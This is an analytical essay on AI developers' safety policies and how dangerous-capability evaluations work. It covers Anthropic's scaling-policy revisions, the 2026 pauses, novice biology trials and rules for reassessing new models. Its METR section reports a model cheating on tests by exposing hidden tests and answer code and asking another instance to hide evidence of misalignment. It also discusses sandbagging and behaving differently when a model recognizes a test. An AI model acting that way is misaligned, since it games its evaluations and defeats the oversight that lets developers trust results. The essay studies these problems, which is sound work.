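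Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary contains support for both sides. The old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which is a good reason to change them. But state-level weight security went from a commitment to a recommendation, which is a loss for anyone who had counted on it. The charge of outright deception seems too strong, because the clause allowing amendments was public. Karnofsky largely concedes the milder charge that Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had.

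Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever lost its belief in safe AI does not replace the old rule, because it takes effect only if the company changes its mind. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice if that belief were false. The old rule dealt with this problem by making the company hold back whenever it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

### Promises that outsiders could check

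In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined its safety levels only up to ASL-3 and committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Whether it had defined ASL-4 by then is disputed, and the answer depends on what "define" means.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had added a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, describing an ability that would require more than ASL-3. It had not described the protections in similar detail, and Karnofsky acknowledges that the old policy said little about the ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards. Because a level in the 2023 policy covered both models and protections, the promise is most naturally read as covering both, and on that reading Anthropic missed the deadline.

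In its defence, the company could point out that it had replaced the 2023 text in October 2024, and that it had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Both defences are reasonable readings of the documents, but they show how much a promise can weaken without anyone openly withdrawing it. Anthropic published no further version until February 2026, when it stopped specifying lists of controls for future levels.

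The best broader evidence concerns a different set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping users recognize AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues broke the eight commitments down into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that measure.

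The researchers scored public disclosures, so a company that got a zero may have protected its weights well and said nothing about it. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders could confirm that companies kept their promises than of whether they did. The promises also were not if-then rules about dangerous capabilities, so the scores do not carry over directly to scaling policies. The low result for weight security is still relevant, because every scaling policy depends on that safeguard and companies have some reason to keep it secret.

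### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also held models back when no published clause plainly required it. In October 2026, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's announcements.

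Amodei described several further delays on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. News reports often treated them as a single delay, but they covered different activities and had different end points.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
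| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While testing and work on controls continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | From November to January, at least six weeks | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement |

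Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents it as a delay to the model's release. But in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and gives no date for resuming. The release pause did not cover everything that Anthropic had ready that autumn. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

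No clause in the RSP clearly required any of this. Amodei told readers that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". But Anthropic had promised only that its chemical and biological protections would not get weaker, and it could keep that promise with a filter that was inadequate for a stronger model. If some of the classifiers were meant to stop hacking, the policy is even less relevant, because its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

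The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead does not fit well either. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". In the statements reporters quoted, he described the pretraining delay as a proactive step "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and did not mention a clause of the RSP.

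OpenAI also paused training in August and September 2026, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's rules for "High" and "Critical" models may also have supported the halt, but the reason KTVU reports concerns the model's behaviour, not either threshold.

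### How much the pauses cost

A company's pause is better evidence of its intentions if it gives up something valuable. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI development, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is paused.

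Both could be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks might lose Anthropic customers or its position against OpenAI and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The 14-day wait matters more in Lifland's model, where keeping to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short for a danger of this size.

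Investors did not obviously treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the essay. They closed almost 16% higher, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, as Tech Trenches points out.

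The same commentary raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. A prospectus filed on 26 October gives some independent reason to believe in the delay. In it, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The company disclosed this before the original start month, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Even so, Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin.

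### What a policy's text predicts

In early May 2025, someone forecasting Anthropic's behaviour from its published rules would have expected it to apply ASL-3 protections to a model that it could not show was far enough from the biological-weapons threshold, and it did so later that month. They would also have expected it to prepare ASL-4 protections or stop when it could not, but it removed that requirement in February 2026. Version 3.0 gave little reason to expect a delay outside the competitor scenarios, yet Anthropic announced several before the end of the year.

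A few cases from one company cannot establish a general rule, but the difficulty of complying plausibly explains the pattern. The policy's text was a good guide to Anthropic's conduct when the company knew how to build the required safeguard and could afford to. It was a poor guide when complying might have meant stopping for years, and it did not point to the delays that followed a summer of incidents in which AI models broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic was also facing public criticism and preparing to sell shares at the time, so we cannot tell how much of its caution came from the incidents.

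thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The pauses are compatible with that view. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept delays that its policy does not demand, but the company chose when they began and will choose when they end. The delays it has described so far were for weeks or months. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old ASL-4 standard in time could have meant pausing for years, and none of the pauses of 2026 tested whether Anthropic would do that.

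## What an evaluation can show about a threshold

A capability threshold can guide a developer only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Nobody can safely test for a catastrophe directly, so developers choose a task based on the harm they fear and use the result to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. They can make mistakes both in choosing the task and in interpreting the result.

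### From a harm to a verdict

The table follows one biological example through six steps.

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A harm in the world | An untrained person releases a pathogen that kills many people | The developer plans for the wrong attacker or overlooks a route to the harm |
| An ability that would enable it | The model can coach a novice through producing a virus | The real obstacle is something else, such as obtaining materials |
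| A proxy task | Novices with access to the model try to produce a harmless virus | The task is easier or harder than the real work, or leaves part of it out |
| A score | The share of novices who succeed | Weak elicitation, faulty scoring or too few attempts distort the number |
| A cut-off | Twice the success rate of novices without the model | Nobody knows what score corresponds to a dangerous amount of help |
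| A judgement | The developer decides whether the model has reached the threshold | The people deciding would bear the cost of a positive verdict |

The doubling in the fifth row is only an illustration, since none of the three companies' thresholds for known biological weapons contains a number. *The current state of RSPs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one reason for such gaps. Good tests are hard to design in advance, even when people agree on which abilities would be dangerous, so policies describe thresholds in general terms without specifying which test result would meet them.

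The post proposes a test for policies, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If another developer adopted a well-written policy and put someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, we should still be confident that the developer would behave safely, or at least that any failure would be obvious. A threshold with no agreed cut-off does badly on this test, because the sceptic could accept every score and still deny that the scores showed "significant" help.

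In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic conceded that it could not yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. The same sentence appears in version 3.1, which Anthropic adopted in April 2026.

This leaves a lot to the final judgement, which can be distorted by the unwelcome consequences of finding that a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under Anthropic's old rules he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Such pressure can more easily affect the verdict unnoticed when the score is ambiguous.

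### Why a success shows more than a failure

A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do it. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. They may have worded the instructions badly, left out a useful tool or allowed too little time. The model may also have refused because its developer trained it to, and someone who stole the weights might be able to train it to stop refusing.

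Even the number of attempts can greatly change an evaluation's result. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent tries. A user who can recognize a right answer could therefore get one from this model most of the time by sampling repeatedly. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, including sampling many answers and keeping the best.

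When a model fails an evaluation, the result shows only that it did not do the task with the methods these testers tried. Further effort might still succeed, even after repeated failures. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, the developer also has to argue that an attacker would not find a much better method. That argument is stronger if the testers removed the model's refusals, gave it good tools and trained it further on the task.

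Successes also need checking, because the model may have seen the answer during training or exploited a flaw in the scoring. In either case, the score reflects a different ability from the one the testers meant to measure.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose testers have dealt with elicitation as well as they can. They run *n* independent attempts at a dangerous task, and the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

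(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The bound is therefore roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
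| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in seven, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. It takes 299 consecutive failures to bring that bound below 1%. The bound is the highest success rate at which the run of failures would not be surprising, and the actual rate could well be zero.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. At that rate, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts matters most for tasks like hacking, where an attempt can take little effort and the attacker can often see at once whether it worked. It matters less in a laboratory, where a wrong instruction can waste weeks and a novice may not know which of several answers is right.

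The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attempts we care about. Suppose the 300 attempts are thirty tries at each of ten tasks. If the model either can or can't do a given task, repeating it adds little, so the testers effectively have only ten results from which to predict performance on an eleventh task. The upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is then about 26%, even if the testers picked the ten at random.

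The formula accounts for bad luck in the sample but can't correct for a poor choice of tasks, tools or prompts. In practice, testers don't pick tasks at random from everything an attacker might try, so even 26% may be too optimistic. Testers also can't bound the success rate of someone who has retrained the model, however many attempts they make with an ordinary prompt.

### A laboratory trial with novices

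Trials with human participants come closer to the real threat than automated tests do, but they are slow and expensive and produce far fewer results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work of this kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, although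 the virus in the trial was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody gave the participants protocols or technical help, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

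The models made no statistically significant difference, but this is far from showing that they had no effect. The interval is so wide that access to a model might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If the internet group's 6.6% is the right baseline, the top of the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17%.

The trial had this problem because so few people finished. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

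Other results point towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of conventional statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Because they ran this analysis after completion rates turned out to be so low, it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

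The results also suggest that written tests may be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. The leading models outperform experts on several sets of questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet both groups of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices often can't spot a wrong answer or ask a better question the way an expert can. Handling cells also takes skills that people may learn more easily from a video than from text.

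But the trial does not set an upper limit on what the models could do. Participants received four hours of training in how to use them. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image. Participants also struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents, a problem that a specialized biology tool might have solved. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

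This is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not transform what an average novice could do in eight weeks. It is weak evidence against a doubling and very little evidence about unusually persistent attackers, the people the threshold is meant to cover. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the threshold would still have no cut-off. Even if we knew the true ratio was exactly 1.42, we would still have to decide whether that was "significant" help.

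### One model and three time horizons

Software tests avoid many of these difficulties, because testers can run a model on hundreds of tasks and score the results automatically. In June, METR (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its result depended mainly on how it scored the model's cheating.

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates the horizon from over a hundred coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day.

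GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

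| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Getting round the task takes the same ability as solving it |

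Each assumption in the last column could be wrong. A model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so the usual rule probably understates its ability. Counting cheating as success could greatly overstate it, because finding the answer key to a long task may be much quicker than doing the task. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

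The confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty about whether the scoring was right. They cover only how much the result might vary if METR repeated the test and scored it the same way. Under the usual scoring rule, the interval's upper end is 40 hours, but a different rule applied to the same runs gives an estimate more than six times that. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons as long as 270 hours.

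METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not much more capable than the best competing models.

That was probably the right decision, but the trend is an awkward basis for it. The trend gives a reasonable idea of what a typical new model can do, but a capability threshold is most useful for atypical models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made a large jump on long tasks, METR's own test could not have shown it, and any warning would have had to come from the scores OpenAI supplied.

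### When a model recognizes a test

Some of the cheating required the model to work out how METR was testing it. More generally, an evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way elsewhere, and a model that recognizes a test might behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

A model's ability to recognize a test weakens some results more than others. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the elicitation may have been weak, or it may have performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of a model's tendencies are even more vulnerable, because good behavior during a test the model recognizes shows only that it can identify what the testers want to see.

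The rule of three shows roughly how much evidence a tester could lose when a model recognizes tests. Suppose a model has an opportunity for sabotage in each of 300 trials and never takes it. If it behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, the upper bound on its rate of sabotage in such situations is 1%. If it recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 provide evidence, and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognizes all of them, the trials provide no upper bound.

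A tester who doesn't know how often the model recognizes a test can't say how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and testers can count these remarks. But the count could be too low, because a model might recognize a test without saying so. Even when a model recognizes a test, that doesn't prove it changed its behaviour. To show that it did, testers would have to compare cases that differ only in whether the model takes them for tests.

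METR reported "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary doesn't give a rate. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR nevertheless found the overt bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had caught it and told METR, which thought the company would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

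On this view, a better test result could be more worrying than a worse one. The argument is sound, but catching clumsy misbehaviour is only limited evidence about careful misbehaviour, because nobody knows what OpenAI's monitoring missed. To tell an improved model from one that hides its behaviour better, an evaluator would need to know how the developer trained it and what the developer's monitoring found. METR says this requires deep access to internal systems and that testing a model before release cannot settle the question.

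### A staff survey as the main evidence

When a model passes nearly all of a developer's tests, the tests can no longer show how close it is to a higher threshold. Anthropic had reached that point with most of its tests of autonomous work by February 2026. In its Risk Report that month, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. For its view of the model's abilities, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

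METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

The survey could not support the conclusion because its answer choices put a 1% chance and a 45% chance in the same box. Even if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

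Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of these exchanges. But even gentle questioning can bias a survey if only people on one side are questioned, because mistakes in the other direction go uncorrected.

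One of the five never answered the question directly. METR noted in its original review that Anthropic had nevertheless counted this person among those who thought the model was below the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and staff read in the introduction that the company would use the survey as a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording a minor problem. It had more serious doubts about whether staff could answer accurately at all, because its own controlled trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

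The reasoning from the survey to the conclusion also had gaps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so a model unable to automate AI research would presumably be unable to automate dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument. It also pointed out that the danger Anthropic described doesn't require full automation. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

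METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field, though it had been public for months. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

So Anthropic was probably right about the model but had not shown it. Some of the best evidence became available only after release, and a policy that requires a decision beforehand can't count on months of public use to make up for a weak survey. METR later reviewed Anthropic's July models and found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold, which suggests that the margin for this kind of error was shrinking.

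### Thresholds that nobody can settle

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where it was in Karnofsky's "grey zone". Its models passed most of the quick tests, but the results did not settle how high the risk was. Laboratory trials had not settled it either, and Anthropic added that they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

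A developer can repeat a written test hundreds of times at little cost, but it measures something far removed from the harm. A laboratory trial comes much closer to the harm, but it may produce too few successes for a precise estimate, such as nine among 153 people. Spending more on trials would help with the small numbers, but it would not produce an agreed cut-off.

In October 2024, a critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected to a policy "this dependent on figuring things out on the fly" for a technology whose dangers might be imminent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi relays an argument from a commentator called aysja that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, the experiment in voluntary self-government has failed, although the company at least noticed. thezvi adds that a developer that says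 it is close to automated research should act accordingly.

These objections rest on a familiar engineering principle that an operator should leave a wider margin when a gauge is unreliable near the danger point. On this view, a developer that can't tell when a model passes a threshold should stop, or add safeguards, while the model is still clearly below it.

Anthropic followed this principle for known biological weapons when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having found the dangerous ability. It could manage the ambiguity because it already had the safeguards. But under version 2.2 of its policy, each time Anthropic applied a precaution at one threshold, it also had to carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the stronger protection required at the next. It had no adequate safeguards ready for the higher thresholds, so failing to rule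 out those thresholds could have meant stopping.

Ambiguity alone therefore does not explain why Anthropic dropped the stricter rule. A company can be unsure whether a model is dangerous and still know what its policy requires in that case. Governments and competitors may not act on an inconclusive result, but that does not justify the company in treating its own model as safe.

The critics are right that uncertainty should make a cautious developer stop earlier, but the developer would still need to measure. A fixed safety margin requires a scale, and Anthropic has already promised a sixfold margin that it could not reliably measure. A developer could avoid needing a scale by stopping as soon as it can no longer argue that a model is below the threshold. In biology, that would have meant stopping in May 2025 if the ASL-3 safeguards had not existed. But the developer would also need a condition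 for starting again, which would be either adequate safeguards or a better test than the one that made it stop.

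## Which new models a policy covers

A developer assesses a model at one point in time and then keeps changing it. It may train the model further, give it new tools, make a smaller version or start again with more computing power. To apply to successors, a scaling policy needs a coverage rule that specifies which of these changes require a new assessment. If a model falls outside the rule, the developer can sell it for months without checking it against any threshold and still comply with its policy.

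Coverage rules depend on several kinds of trigger, and each can miss something.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rise in effective compute | Fourfold, in Anthropic's RSP from October 2024 to February 2026 | A gain that the chosen tests do not register |
| Elapsed time | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, in the same versions | A jump soon after the last assessment |
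| A judgement | "Significantly more capable", in version 3.4 of the RSP | An improvement that the developer overlooks or plays down |
| A release | OpenAI's rule for deploying "High" models | Use inside the company |
| A calendar | A Risk Report every three to six months, in version 3.4 | A model that arrives between reports |

Google DeepMind's review of safety cases also depends on a release, but OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models applies whether or not the model is released. Whenever a rule depends on a release, the developer has to decide whether an update to an old product counts as a new release.

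### Measuring the size of a change

Anthropic's most precise coverage rule was in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last comprehensively tested model. A model qualified if it showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Qualifying models needed a comprehensive assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

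Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a developer trains a model with three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic inferred the figure from performance. Suppose *S*(*C*) is the score that the baseline model's training method would reach with an amount of computation *C*. If the baseline model used *C*₀ and the new model scores *s*, the rise in effective compute is the number *K* for which

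*S*(*K* × *C*₀) = *s*.

A model has a *K* of 4 if it performs as well as the baseline would have with four times the training computation, even if the developer used no extra hardware.

This measure is better than counting hardware, but it depends on the tests behind *S*. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A weighted mix can hide a dangerous improvement in one subject. If ten tests count equally and a model gains 30 points on the virology test alone, its average rises by only 3 points.

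The measure also fails if the tests become too easy. In August 2026, Anthropic said its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the tests behind a compute trigger had the same problem, a twofold and a fourfold improvement could produce almost the same score.

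Anthropic used calendar time to account for fine-tuning and elicitation because it had no metric for their effects. Its first policy set the interval between evaluations at three months. Anthropic extended this to six months in October 2024, explaining in its changelog that the shorter interval made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

The pace of progress determines whether the fourfold compute trigger or the six-month limit applies first. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute each year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would apply first. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year and reach the fourfold trigger in less than four months.

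### Three doublings

Suppose a developer assesses a model whenever effective compute has risen fourfold since the last assessment. It assesses model A and then trains three successors, each with twice the effective compute of the one before. Suppose also that all this happens before any time limit applies.

| Model | Effective compute (A = 1) | Rise since the last assessed model | Assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
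| A | 1 | Starting point | Yes |
| B | 2 | 2× | No |
| C | 4 | 4× | Yes |
| D | 8 | 2× | No |

The developer tests A and C but can release B and D without a full assessment. D has eight times the effective compute of A and twice that of C, and no further assessment is due until a model reaches 16 times A's effective compute. The developer could also skip D and train a model with 15.9 times A's effective compute, almost four times C's, without triggering another assessment.

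Anthropic applied its fourfold threshold by comparing each model's effective compute with that of the last model it had comprehensively assessed. The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the threshold. If each new model had twice the effective compute of the one before, a developer that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would never have to test any of them. After five doublings, its newest model would have 32 times the effective compute of the only one it had assessed.

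The gap can also grow during testing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would "ideally" finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. If effective compute were rising 81-fold a year, it would grow by 44% in that month. A developer that kept training would have a model with almost six times the effective compute of the last assessed one by the time it got its results.

### What a safety buffer does

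A buffer is meant to keep a model that passes one test from reaching the threshold before the next. Under the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, a model would pass only if reaching the threshold required at least six times as much effective compute.

In the example, if C passes at 4 with this buffer, the threshold can be no lower than 24, so D, at 8, is well below it. The next assessment is due at 16, and from there the developer could increase effective compute by another half before reaching the threshold. Without the buffer, C might pass even if the threshold were 4.1. D would then be well past the threshold, but the coverage rule would not require the developer to assess it.

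The calculation works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic judged that lacking a buffer in one domain posed minimal risk, partly because capabilities were then improving more smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. If an ability appeared suddenly, or someone found a much better way of drawing it out, a model could cross the whole buffer without any increase in training compute.

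Testers also cannot test a model with six times the effective compute until someone trains it, so they have to extrapolate its performance. Anthropic could not do this confidently, and it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used less exact substitutes. Staff informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of testing. They also had to leave a margin in case a customer fine-tuned the model, or a thief stole it and improved it over the following months. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

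Shortening the interval as a model approaches the threshold is sensible and does not require one buffer for every situation. But the officer would need to know that the model was close, and the fixed buffer was difficult because it required the same measurement. Anthropic also had a stricter rule. If it could not secure a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause training of any other model with equal or greater effective compute, with no fourfold allowance.

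### Anthropic's present rule

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and the policy contains no compute trigger for new assessments. Each report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must include every model publicly available on that date, as well as some internal models.

Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. This probably makes the reports more thorough, but it also means a new model can go longer before a report covers it. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date and publishes the report 30 days later, the next report may not appear for another six months. The model could then be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it.

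Two other kinds of document reduce this gap. Anthropic publishes system cards with new models, and it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Version 3.4 gives no numerical definition of "significantly more capable", as version 2.2 did for "notably more capable", so an outsider cannot calculate when Anthropic must publish this analysis.

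Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview separately, in a risk report published between its general reports of February and August 2026. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That gap is exactly the 30 days allowed. Claude Opus 5 came out after 15 July, so Anthropic did not have to include it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

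Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also came out after the coverage date, and Anthropic assessed them in their own system card. Anthropic rated their risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, and referred readers to the August report for the reason. So a reader may need the card for the new tests and the August report for part of the reasoning.

### Models that stay inside the company

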